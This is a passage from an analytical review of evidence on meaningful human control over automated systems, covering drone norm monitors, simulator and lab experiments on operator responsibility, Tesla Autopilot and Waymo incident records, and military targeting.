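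If the flight record is accurate and detailed enough, a monitor of this kind can show whether a drone kept to its stated norms, and an investigator doesn't need access to the manufacturer's software. People can also read and criticize the norms. None of the three in the scenario protects privacy, so a drone could film a village for an hour and the debrief would report no violation. Verdiesen suggests adding privacy in future work, but a person had to notice the omission, because the monitor checks only the norms written down for it.

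A clean debrief may even make such omissions harder to challenge. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which proposes a different method with a similar name, warns that failures in human governance can spread unnoticed through the rest of a system. Structured, auditable records may then make those failures more serious by giving the results more authority.

The monitor is also weak evidence for tracking, which requires a system to respond when the relevant reasons change. Suppose aid workers open a field hospital an hour after take-off and the commander closes the airspace above it, but the drone is out of contact and flies over the hospital. A reviewer using the coordinates from before take-off would find the flight compliant, while one using the new coordinates would find a violation that the drone could not have avoided. Either way, the system failed to respond to the commander's new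 reason, and the remedy may be a better data link rather than a new norm.

The approval and the debrief can help with tracing by leading an investigator to the people involved, but they don't show that the approving officer understood what the drone might do. Verdiesen considers it an advantage that users need no technical knowledge of the drone's internal workings, and they probably don't need any to compare a path with a map. But to approve a flight responsibly, an officer would have to know how the drone behaves when, for example, it loses its GPS signal, and the procedure doesn't test for that knowledge. In the diagrams, every violation reaches the debrief report, but a model of the procedure can't show whether officers would read the report carefully or change the next flight because of it.

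## Experiments with human operators

Verdiesen's diagrams assume that people carry out each check. Researchers can test such assumptions in experiments that put people in charge of an automated system and record what they do, what they understand and how much control they feel they have. Most of these experiments are small, and they show that how much control people feel they have can differ a lot from how much they contribute.

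### Steering together or taking turns

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator at Delft to compare two ways of dividing the steering between a driver and the automation. Under haptic shared control, both turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's force through it. Under traded control, control of the steering passes back and forth between them. A light push on the wheel switched the automation off, and the automation gradually resumed steering once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

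The 24 drivers were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. They wore virtual-reality headsets and could steer but not brake or accelerate. Each trial lasted about 100 seconds, during which they overtook nine slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Each person drove once without automation and four times in each automated mode, in random order.

In every automated trial, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed him, and would hit him unless the driver intervened. After each trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle".

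Drivers reacted to the failure sooner, used less force and came less close to a collision under shared control than under traded control. They also took over more often, but the researchers counted a takeover under shared control whenever the driver and the automation began to push against each other, and under traded control whenever the driver switched the automation off. They also used different signals in the two modes to decide when a driver had reacted. The advantage of shared control was 1.3 standard deviations for reaction time, but only about a third of a standard deviation for the time left before a possible collision, which doesn't depend on these definitions.

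Drivers also gave higher ratings for control, safety, trust, cooperation and understanding the car under shared control. The researchers had made no predictions about these differences, so they treat them as leads for later studies. Drivers felt about equally responsible in both modes.

George and colleagues had made 15 predictions about which behaviour would go with which rating. Only one held.

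| Rating | Behaviour expected with a higher rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Faster reactions | The opposite: slower reactions (p = 0.014) |
| | Less force, fewer steering reversals, a smoother path, more time before a collision | No clear link |
| The car understood me | Less pushing against each other | Confirmed (p = 0.001) |
| | Fewer takeovers | No clear link |
| I understood the car | Less pushing against each other, fewer steering reversals | No clear link |
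| We worked together | Less pushing against each other, less force, fewer steering reversals, fewer takeovers | No clear link |
| I felt responsible | More takeovers, larger departures from the automation's path | No clear link |

The result for reaction time is strange, because a driver who reacts late has less time to change what happens. Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent, but George and colleagues doubt this because drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster under shared control. They suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make the driver more aware of having acted. However, their analysis already allowed for the difference between the modes, so complacency could still explain the link within each mode. The result could also be chance. A common correction for 15 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003, and the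 result for reaction time doesn't meet this threshold, although the result for pushing against each other does.

The confirmed link also needs careful interpretation, because the automation followed a pre-recorded path and could not understand the drivers. Drivers felt understood when it happened to push the wheel the same way they did, so a carmaker might raise this rating by making the wheel softer without making the car more responsive to the driver's reasons.

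Drivers commented mostly on particular moments, which averages over a whole trial may hide. They disliked abrupt handovers and forces that opposed what they were trying to do, and liked being able to override the car easily. They were probably more alert than they would be on a real road, because the researchers had warned them that the system might cause collisions and it then failed in every automated trial. Both modes were simple versions without warning sounds.

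### What steering data leave out

The experiment is also a chapter of Suryana's dissertation. Suryana concludes that behavioural data can capture aspects of tracking in particular events, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Steering data can reveal some failures of tracking because they record what both the driver and the automation do. If the automation turns towards the motorcyclist while the driver pushes the other way, it is not responding to her wish to avoid him. The data also show whether the car as a whole then changes course. They don't show why she pushed, and they provide little information about more distal reasons, such as a traffic law that neither she nor the automation took into account.

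Tracing depends on what a person understood, which steering data alone can't reveal. Suppose two drivers swerve at the same moment with the same force, producing identical steering data. One knows that the system sometimes misses motorcyclists and accepts that she has to watch for them. The other was just startled, and thinks the manufacturer is responsible for whatever the car does.

This argument supports Suryana's conclusion more strongly than the lack of an observed link between takeovers and felt responsibility, since a study of 24 people could easily have missed a modest link. A rating of felt responsibility also tests tracing only in part. It doesn't cover what the driver knew about the system, and the car's actions might trace back to an engineer. Questions and interviews can provide some of this missing information, and Suryana also uses interviews with Tesla drivers.

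In a proposition accompanying the dissertation, Suryana argues that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Some comments from drivers in the simulator fit this, linking responsibility to dangerous overtaking and to distrust of the system. But making a car feel dangerous to keep its driver alert might also make it more dangerous, a conflict that George and colleagues warn about. Most of their drivers gave high ratings for responsibility after simply being told that they had to intervene.

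### Counting interventions in a burning building

George and colleagues modelled their mix of ratings and behavioural data on the firefighting-robot study by Verhagen and colleagues, in which nobody operated a robot. The five experts who assessed the evaluation cascade also discussed how to measure control over a robot that makes routine decisions itself and hands a human the moral ones, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim.

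The robot may wrongly treat a moral decision as routine, and the operator then has to take it back. Verhagen and colleagues sort the operator's responses into categories from signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines pick out signals from noise:

| | The operator takes the decision back | The operator leaves it to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has kept a moral decision | Hit | Miss |
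| The robot has kept a routine decision | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of wrongly kept moral decisions that the operator takes back. If the robot wrongly keeps ten moral decisions and the operator takes back seven of them, along with 21 routine ones, her hit rate is 70 per cent, but only a quarter of her 28 interventions were necessary.

Two of the experts thought that the hit rate mattered for meaningful human control, and unnecessary interventions much less. This is reasonable if a missed moral decision could lead to a death and an unnecessary intervention takes a few seconds. But an operator who takes back every decision has a perfect hit rate without understanding anything about the robot, and will probably be too busy to think about the decisions that matter. Measuring the rate of unnecessary interventions alongside the hit rate would help identify such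 an operator.

The experts agreed that the reason for a miss matters. If the operator was overloaded, the designers had asked too much of her. If she had no way of knowing that a decision was a moral one, she shouldn't be blamed, and responsibility may lie with a designer or with nobody.

### Nurses and too few hospital beds

Experiments at TNO did put professionals to work with a machine on moral decisions. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked experienced ambulance nurses to play the doctor in a simulated pandemic. They had to send each arriving patient to intensive care, a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each nurse first worked alone and then with a software agent in three kinds of team:

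- **Advice.** The agent recommends a level of care, and the nurse makes every decision.
- **Divided decisions.** The agent handles routine cases and gives the nurse those that raise a moral conflict, such as two patients with equal claims to the last bed. The nurse can change this division.
- **Supervised autonomy.** The agent makes every decision, based partly on values the nurse stated beforehand, while the nurse watches.

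In the last two teams, the agent gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms and 1 for mild ones. The nurse had also answered a questionnaire about whether age, profession, gender or having children should affect priority, and each preference added or subtracted 0.25 points. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 to the ward, and the rest home.

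Suppose a nurse favours people under 60, medical workers and parents. A 45-year-old paramedic with children and average symptoms scores 2.75 and goes to intensive care. A 70-year-old teacher with average symptoms and no children scores 1.25 and is sent home. If the teacher's symptoms were severe, he would score 2.25 and get a bed on the ward, still less care than the healthier paramedic receives. The agent has followed the nurse's answers exactly, but she might be appalled by the result. She gave her answers one at a time and may never have considered their combined effect.

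The nurses found the simulation believable. They felt in control of the team's moral decisions when they could see the consequences soon afterward. When the consequences came much later, they felt less in control and less responsible. Nurses who contribute mainly by filling in a questionnaire beforehand would probably feel this way most often.

The participants also made little use of the agents' explanations during the task, perhaps because they were short of time or trusted the agents too much. Afterwards, though, they called the explanations useful. A designer who relied on interviews alone might have concluded that the explanations were working.

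This exploratory study relied on interviews and on nurses thinking aloud, so it can't establish how large these effects are. All the nurses also went through the conditions in the same order, so they might have felt differently about later teams simply because they had more practice.

Van der Waa and colleagues propose measuring how much control the human feels, whether the team follows written ethical guidelines, and whether its behaviour matches the human's own values. A team could pass the last two checks by luck if the patients were easy cases, so an experimenter should also change one of the nurse's answers and see whether care changes for the right patients.

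Another problem with the advice design is that advice can influence the judgement researchers compare it with. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, cites an experiment in which people who worked with an industrial robot became more willing to break a moral rule for the greater good. If a nurse agrees with an agent after hearing its advice, the agent may have tracked her values or changed her mind. Asking for her decision before showing her the advice would help to distinguish the two.

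The same work criticises earlier laboratory studies for using brief encounters and dilemmas with only two options. The military scenarios of HFM-322, a NATO research group on meaningful human control, could provide richer test material, but a scenario provides evidence about control only after researchers have tested operators in it.

### The human's share in an outcome

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University calculate how much of the variation in the outcome comes from the human rather than the machine, instead of asking people how much control they have. They call this share of the variation the human's causal responsibility. They think meaningful human control requires at least some of it.

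Suppose a system classifies an object and a person then decides what to do. With *Y* for the system's classification and *X* for the person's choice, the share is:

share = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a choice between two options, it is 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0 if we know in advance what the person will choose. *H*(*X*) is our uncertainty about the choice before we know the system's classification, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is what remains afterwards. *H*(*X*, *Y*) is our uncertainty about the choice and the classification together.

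If the person sometimes attacks and sometimes doesn't, but always does what the system indicates, her choice is certain once we know *Y*, so her share is 0. If her choices are unrelated to the system's classifications, her share is 1.

To test the model, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. The students saw rectangles and had to reject the defective ones, which made up 40 per cent and were longer on average. The lengths of defective and intact rectangles overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A classification system turned a light red for items it classified as defective and green for the others. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two such systems, and only the last 50 with each counted.

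The most revealing case is a weak inspector with a good system. Judging as well as possible on her own, she would be right about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 87 per cent for the system's light. She should therefore overrule the light only when a rectangle is extremely short or long. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 items if she followed this rule perfectly, and if she instead used the average cut-off lengths of students in a second experiment.

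| Inspector | Red, rejects | Red, accepts | Green, rejects | Green, accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4,170 | 80 | 74 | 5,676 |
| With students' average cut-offs | 3,785 | 465 | 505 | 5,245 |

For the ideal inspector, *H*(*X*) is about 0.98 bits, since she rejects and accepts items almost equally often. Once we know the colour of the light, only about 0.11 bits remain, because she almost always follows it:

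share = 0.11 / 0.98 ≈ 12%

The inspector with the students' cut-offs overrules the light far more often. About 0.46 bits of uncertainty remain once we know the colour, so her share is roughly 47 per cent, close to what Douer and Meyer measured.

A bigger share makes her a worse inspector. If she always followed the light, she would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, and the ideal inspector would be right 87.8 per cent of the time. With the students' cut-offs, accuracy falls to 85.5 per cent, because most of the extra disagreements with the light are mistakes.

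### Expected, measured and felt shares

In the second experiment, 30 students, all weak inspectors, used two good systems. One matched the students' priorities, and the other was overcautious, showing red for about 80 per cent of items so that it would hardly ever miss a defect. In both experiments, students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. The first four rows below come from the first experiment.

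| Inspector and system | Expected share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inspector, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak inspector, good system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good inspector, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good inspector, good system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak inspector, good system (repeated) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak inspector, overcautious system | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

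The three measures mostly rose and fell together across the six conditions. The correlation was 0.98 between expected and measured shares, and 0.94 between measured shares and felt contribution. Both correlations use the average for each condition, so they don't show that an individual student could judge her own share accurately.

The model was least accurate for weak inspectors with a good system, whose measured share was over three times the expected share in both experiments. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. The students noticed that they were contributing less than with the other systems, but not that they should have contributed even less.

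How much students felt they contributed also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they actually contributed. An operator who had heard that a weapon's software was excellent might therefore feel that she contributed little, even if she often overruled it.

The overcautious system shows why an operator's decision to rely on a system depends on more than the system's ability. Only about half of its red lights were correct, because its designers had put much more weight on catching every defect than the students did. The students mostly used their own judgement, as the model predicted. An officer may likewise have good reason to overrule an accurate weapon if its designers cared less than she does about sparing civilians.

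In the weapon example from their 2018 paper, Douer and Meyer find that an operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, provided the two have the same priorities. It makes no difference whether she must approve each attack or can only stop it. But the model ignores time and assumes a rational operator who knows how good the machine is, so it leaves out much of what makes supervision difficult in practice.

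### After a single accident

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two further measures for investigating how much a person contributed to one accident, which can't be determined from an average over many decisions. Both measures are for cases in which the human made the final choice.

To measure a person's share in forming a belief, one compares what she would rationally have believed from all the evidence, from the machine's information alone, and from her own observations alone. Her share is 0 if the belief based on all the evidence matches the one based on the machine's information, and 1 if it matches the one based on her own observations.

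The other measure asks whether her action was reasonable given what she knew:

reasonableness = e^(*U*(chosen action) − *U*(best action))

*U* is the expected value of an action, including its costs. The best action scores 1. If holding fire had a value of 3 and the operator chose an attack with a value of 1, she would score e^(−2), or about 0.14. But the score depends heavily on the units. If the investigator had set the values at 0.3 and 0.1, the same attack would score about 0.82. Two investigators who agreed on every fact and on the relative value of each action could still reach very different verdicts if they used different scales.

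### When the measures disagree

Douer and Meyer's share does not measure understanding. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin to decide whether to attack would have a share of 100 per cent. The share would be near zero for an operator who carefully checked every target and agreed with an excellent machine, even if she would have caught any serious mistake it made.

It also leaves out whatever people decide before the machine starts work. Under supervised autonomy, a nurse's live share is zero because the agent makes every decision, yet her questionnaire answers can determine who gets intensive care. It would likewise miss the limits a commander sets on a weapon's area and targets before launch, which Wood considers a strong form of control. To include such choices, researchers would have to vary them too and measure how much the outcomes change.

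Felt responsibility is misleading in other ways. In *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions available to people overseeing a system affected how responsible they felt, but there was no significant difference between two, four and six actions. If that holds in other settings, a designer could give an operator more options without making her feel more responsible, even if those options gave her much more control.

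An experimenter could not use ratings or shares to distinguish the operator who checks the map from the one who waits for the light. Both might say they felt in control. If both approved every target, *H*(*X*) would be zero for each, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Seeded errors (wrong targets included on purpose) would help, but an operator who rejected targets at random would also catch some of them. The experimenter would therefore also need to count how many proper targets the operator rejected and ask her why.

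## Evidence from automated vehicles on public roads

Ordinary traffic produces many situations that a car handles badly, without anyone planting errors. Interviews, crash data and official inquiries can show some of what the people in charge did in those situations. Most of this evidence concerns Level 2 systems, as defined by the engineering association SAE International, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3 on the same scale, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver has to take over when prompted.

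### When Tesla drivers felt safe

*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Tesla drivers feel safe when the car acts on their reasons. It used 99 of 103 existing interviews with people who had access to "Full Self-Driving Beta" (FSD Beta), a test version of software that, despite its name, is only a Level 2 system. The interviewers had recruited them through social media and asked about safety, trust and their habits, not about meaningful human control.

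The researchers searched the transcripts for passages in which a word for a driving task, such as "brake", appeared near a word about safety or trust, such as "relax" or "rely". They then judged how the driver felt and whether the car had done what the driver expected, and counted the latter as tracking. The study therefore covers only the tracking condition, and only the driver's reasons. The table adds up the passages about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

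| How the driver felt | The car did what the driver expected | The car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

The pattern is strong, but the two judgements aren't independent, because a driver who says he felt unsafe will usually describe the car doing something he didn't want. The numbers are also counts of passages, so one talkative driver could supply several.

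The 13 passages in which drivers felt safe although the car had not done what they expected are more informative, because the drivers felt safe for different reasons. Some felt safe because they could easily step in, including one who kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. Others assumed that the car knew better. One of them had started to defer to the car after it impressed him by moving into a lane that became the faster one only ten seconds later.

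### Hands on the wheel

Suryana's dissertation uses the same 99 interviews to assess both conditions. For tracking, it examines whether four safety features worked as Tesla describes and whether drivers felt safe with them. Blind-spot monitoring and the feature that keeps the car in its lane met both criteria in more than 80 per cent of the relevant passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a more mixed record. They prevented crashes with vehicles that drivers hadn't seen, but the cars also braked for obstacles that weren't there, and one driver had to steer around a piece of wood on the highway.

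This part of the analysis treats feeling safe as a sign that the car has tracked the driver's expectations. The 2024 paper gives a good reason not to do this. A driver can feel safe because she is ready to correct the car's mistakes, and the analysis would then count her alertness as evidence that the car tracked her expectations.

Suryana based the criteria for tracing on Tesla's instructions, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car and accept responsibility for it. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned keeping one hand on it. For 28, readiness to intervene depended on the system. They were typically more prepared with FSD Beta, which also drives in cities, than with Autopilot, Tesla's more established system, on a highway. Nineteen explicitly accepted responsibility, and one expected to lose in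 court if he blamed Autopilot. These figures count only the drivers who raised each point, so the other 80 did not necessarily reject responsibility.

Drivers who trusted the car more were less ready to take over from it, even though they knew they would be to blame for a crash. Accepting responsibility evidently didn't keep them attentive, which is a problem for any company that relies on its terms and conditions to make drivers supervise the car.

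Tesla's instructions are also a poor test of tracing, because a driver can follow them without understanding what the car can do. The car checks for a turning force on the wheel, so some drivers rested the weight of a hand on it or jiggled it when a prompt appeared. A log of that force doesn't show which drivers were watching the road.

Suryana concludes that Tesla's systems "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control. This is probably right, but "fully" makes it an easy conclusion to reach. In one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever say that a system is fully under meaningful human control. Suryana therefore presents the result as a diagnosis of where control fails, and recommends checking what drivers report against data from their cars. FSD Beta users may also have been more careful than ordinary drivers, because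 Tesla chose them partly by their safety scores.

### Time to brake

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, had access to such data for cars that crashed. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially said to be in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal.

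For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten in 19 of those. For 135 crashes, they had records of how the driver responded. In 82 per cent of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 per cent the driver steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, drove at highway speed into the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA found that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

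This is some of the clearest evidence of the difference between available and exercised control. The drivers had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and often had enough time to use them, but most used neither until it was too late. They had also met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement, so meeting those criteria didn't mean that a driver was paying attention. The cars failed the tracking condition because they didn't respond to an obvious reason to brake. The drivers were not able to perform the role that Tesla had given them, which weakens the case for tracing the outcome to them, as the tracing condition requires.

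But the sample includes only crashes, not cases where the driver braked in time, so the 82 per cent doesn't measure how often people supervise Autopilot badly. Nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate from Tesla's data either, because the company automatically receives information mostly about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags went off in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to American police in 2021.

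NHTSA also found crashes in which drivers seem to have taken over without knowing it. In 55 cases, the driver apparently turned the wheel hard enough to switch off automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane or changed direction, and 43 of them crashed within five seconds. Each of these cases would look like a driver exercising control in a count of takeovers. No sensor records what a driver believes the car is doing, so NHTSA had to infer the driver's mistake from what happened next.

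Autopilot's design was part of the problem. It resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and stopped steering if they persisted, whereas the competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA thought that this could discourage drivers from staying involved, and that the name "Autopilot" led them to trust the system too much. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a role. If the misuse was foreseeable, people at Tesla could have foreseen it, so an investigator looking for someone who meets the tracing condition should consider them as well as the driver. Tesla recalled its Autopilot cars in December 2023 and acknowledged that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. The crash figures predate the recall, so they can't be used to judge whether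 the remedy worked.

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) analyses two Tesla crashes and a case in which a company's decisions mattered even more. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and determined 1.3 seconds before it that the car needed to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking during automated driving, and the system wasn't designed to alert the operator, who was distracted. Calvert and colleagues treat the failure to brake as a failure of tracking. On tracing, they doubt that a person whose only task is to monitor a car can stay attentive enough to do it.

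### What companies and regulators can change

*Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) examines whether changes to cars and training improve control. One of its cases began at the end of 2020, when Tesla let people play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. Tesla said the games were for passengers, but nothing prevented the driver from playing. NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2021 that covered more than half a million cars, and Tesla locked the games within about a week. The same year, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and web pages while moving, reported this to NHTSA and recalled the cars.

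Calvert and colleagues connect this case to tracing, because a driver who is playing a game can't act as a reliable backup. Locking the screen removes that distraction but doesn't make supervision less boring. Calvert and colleagues also cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated vehicle. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres in 2 seconds and 780 metres in 26 seconds.

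Their second case, driver training, also concerns tracing. In one experiment they cite, people given only the operating manual took almost ten times as long to turn their full attention to the road when necessary as people given specific training. The third case concerns tracking in cars that learn from experience. Engineers train these systems towards narrow goals, such as detecting objects accurately, and don't explicitly build in the wider human reasons that the car should follow. This case is more a warning than evidence from use, since the authors thought that cars that learn to control all their own movements were still far off.

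In *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) argue more broadly that drivers of Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles often lack meaningful control. They draw on a workshop with 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government, who agreed that many drivers overestimate what their car can do and that some don't know which mode it is in. The experts also considered it unrealistic to expect someone in a Level 3 car to step in whenever necessary. These points mostly concern tracing. On tracking, Calvert and Zgonnikov want regulators to test how a car behaves and how it and its driver affect each other's behaviour, instead of approving car and driver separately.

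The main regulatory proposals are:

- **Continuous driver assessment.** Drivers would have regular checks or further training as software updates change what their car does, possibly in a simulator.
- **Continuing certification of vehicles.** Regulators would assess software updates as well as the car that left the factory.
- **Backup for human failure.** Cars would need a safe fallback for drivers who don't respond.

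Calvert and Zgonnikov support the workshop's main recommendations but say that its statements don't necessarily match their own opinions. The workshop produced expert judgement rather than new measurements, but NHTSA's cases of unintended takeovers support the point about drivers who don't know which mode the car is in. Continuous assessment would also have an advantage over interviews and crash reports because it would test what drivers understand before something goes wrong, although a pass wouldn't show that a driver was paying attention at a particular time.

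### Remote staff for driverless taxis

People can still help a driverless taxi. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The vehicles drove more than four million miles a week. Agents don't watch them continuously but answer when a vehicle sends a question, and the vehicle can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialised team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle.

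Nobody monitors the vehicle continuously (human on the loop), and a person takes part in its decisions (human in the loop) only when it requests help, so this arrangement fits neither of the usual descriptions of the human role. If the vehicle misclassifies a situation with high confidence, it will not request help, and no agent will know that there is an error to correct.

The most detailed public test of automated vehicles has been how they respond to stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In 2025, regulators opened an inquiry after a news report showed a Waymo vehicle driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Waymo issued a recall that December, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year (The Star, *NTSB says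 Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026).

An automated vehicle again passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, this time with a human involved. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, the vehicle stopped for the bus and sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

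The vehicle had at first done what the law required, so human involvement made tracking worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurances that a vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard is probably weakest when the vehicle most needs help. In this case, the vehicle had requested help because its system was uncertain about the signals, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer.

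The record is good for tracing in one respect, because the NTSB knows what question the vehicle sent, how the agent answered and where the agent was. It is much harder to know whether the agent looked closely at the stop arms or understood that "No" would send the vehicle past the bus, because a missing view of the signals, a hurried glance and a misunderstanding of the question could all have produced the same answer. Markey's office suggests that a slow connection may have given the agent outdated information. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres, which seems too short to explain the mistake, though the delay in this case may have been longer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

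In another case, a Waymo vehicle travelling at 17 miles an hour in Santa Monica braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB records that a remote agent called the emergency number and later directed the vehicle to the kerb. This help was useful, but it could begin only after the collision, so it is not evidence that a person had any control over the collision itself.

Practices differ widely between companies. Markey's office found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles an hour, while most of the other companies say that their staff only advise. Half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need a local driving licence, not an American one. Average delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which runs driverless lorries,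 starts recording when a remote specialist opens the software and links the session to that person. If investigators can obtain the recording, it could help with tracing by showing what information the specialist had.

### Why few interventions prove little

None of the seven companies would tell Senator Markey's office how often remote staff intervene. The office argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Markey has announced a bill that would require reporting and set rules on where remote staff work, their qualifications and connection delays. May Mobility, one of the seven, replied that such numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading" (its reply is in the same collection as Aurora's letter).

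Companies are partly right that intervention counts can mislead, though the argument is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to publish them. The count can fall because vehicles have become safer and need less help, but also because they have stopped asking for help when they should, or because drivers have stopped paying attention. Two fleets could each report ten interventions over a million miles even if people in the first dealt with all ten situations that needed human help, while people in the second noticed only ten out of 100.

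A high number of interventions is just as ambiguous, because it may come from poor software or from cautious software that requests help with every unusual bus. Some interventions also make things worse, as the answer in Austin did, and others are accidental, as when drivers switched off Autopilot's steering without meaning to. To work out a hit rate like the one for the firefighting robot, we would need to know how many situations required a person to act. That number is especially hard to establish on public roads, because when a person misses a sign of danger and no crash follows, there is usually nothing to investigate.

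## Evidence from military use

Military operators can also miss a sign of danger without anyone finding out, and armed forces keep many of their records secret. Much of the best public evidence comes from a few incidents in which an automated weapon shot down a friendly aircraft and officials had to explain why. But investigators first have to decide whose control to examine, because the person who fires is usually one of the last people involved in an attack.

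### Decisions before the launch

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has studied how armed forces choose and attack targets. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she questions the assumption that people have meaningful control over a crewed weapon just because they operate it directly.

In a planned NATO attack, a commander sets the aims. Staff then study possible targets, specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and lawyers advise on whether the attack is legal. A commander approves the target and assigns it to a unit, whose crew plans and carries out the mission. Afterwards, others assess the result.

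Suppose a pilot drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto a building. Other people worked out the coordinates, chose the bomb and estimated how many civilians were nearby, perhaps days earlier. The pilot can still refuse to release the bomb, but she can't tell from the cockpit whether the building is a command post or a school. If meaningful control requires her to know the target well at the moment of release, she may lack it even though her weapon isn't autonomous.

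Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice, and concludes that the concept is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* makes a similar argument using a scenario in which a strike kills six noncombatants. It argues that asking only whether the operator had control overlooks the designers and the campaign planner who authorised the weapon's use in that area.

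When control is spread over so many people, each may do their own part well and rely on the others for the rest. The planners may know the building, and the engineers may know how the weapon fails, but perhaps nobody understands enough to meet the tracing condition. An investigator can use Ekelhof's account to decide where to look for control, but the people there may not have enough of it. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, consider control at the point of use more decisive than control at earlier stages such as research and development. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 provide evidence for both views.

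### One minute over Kuwait

Patriot is an American air and missile defence system with a radar, a control station and several launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with it as an engineering psychologist. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. The automatic mode came from an older system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are more kinds of aircraft and missile to tell apart.

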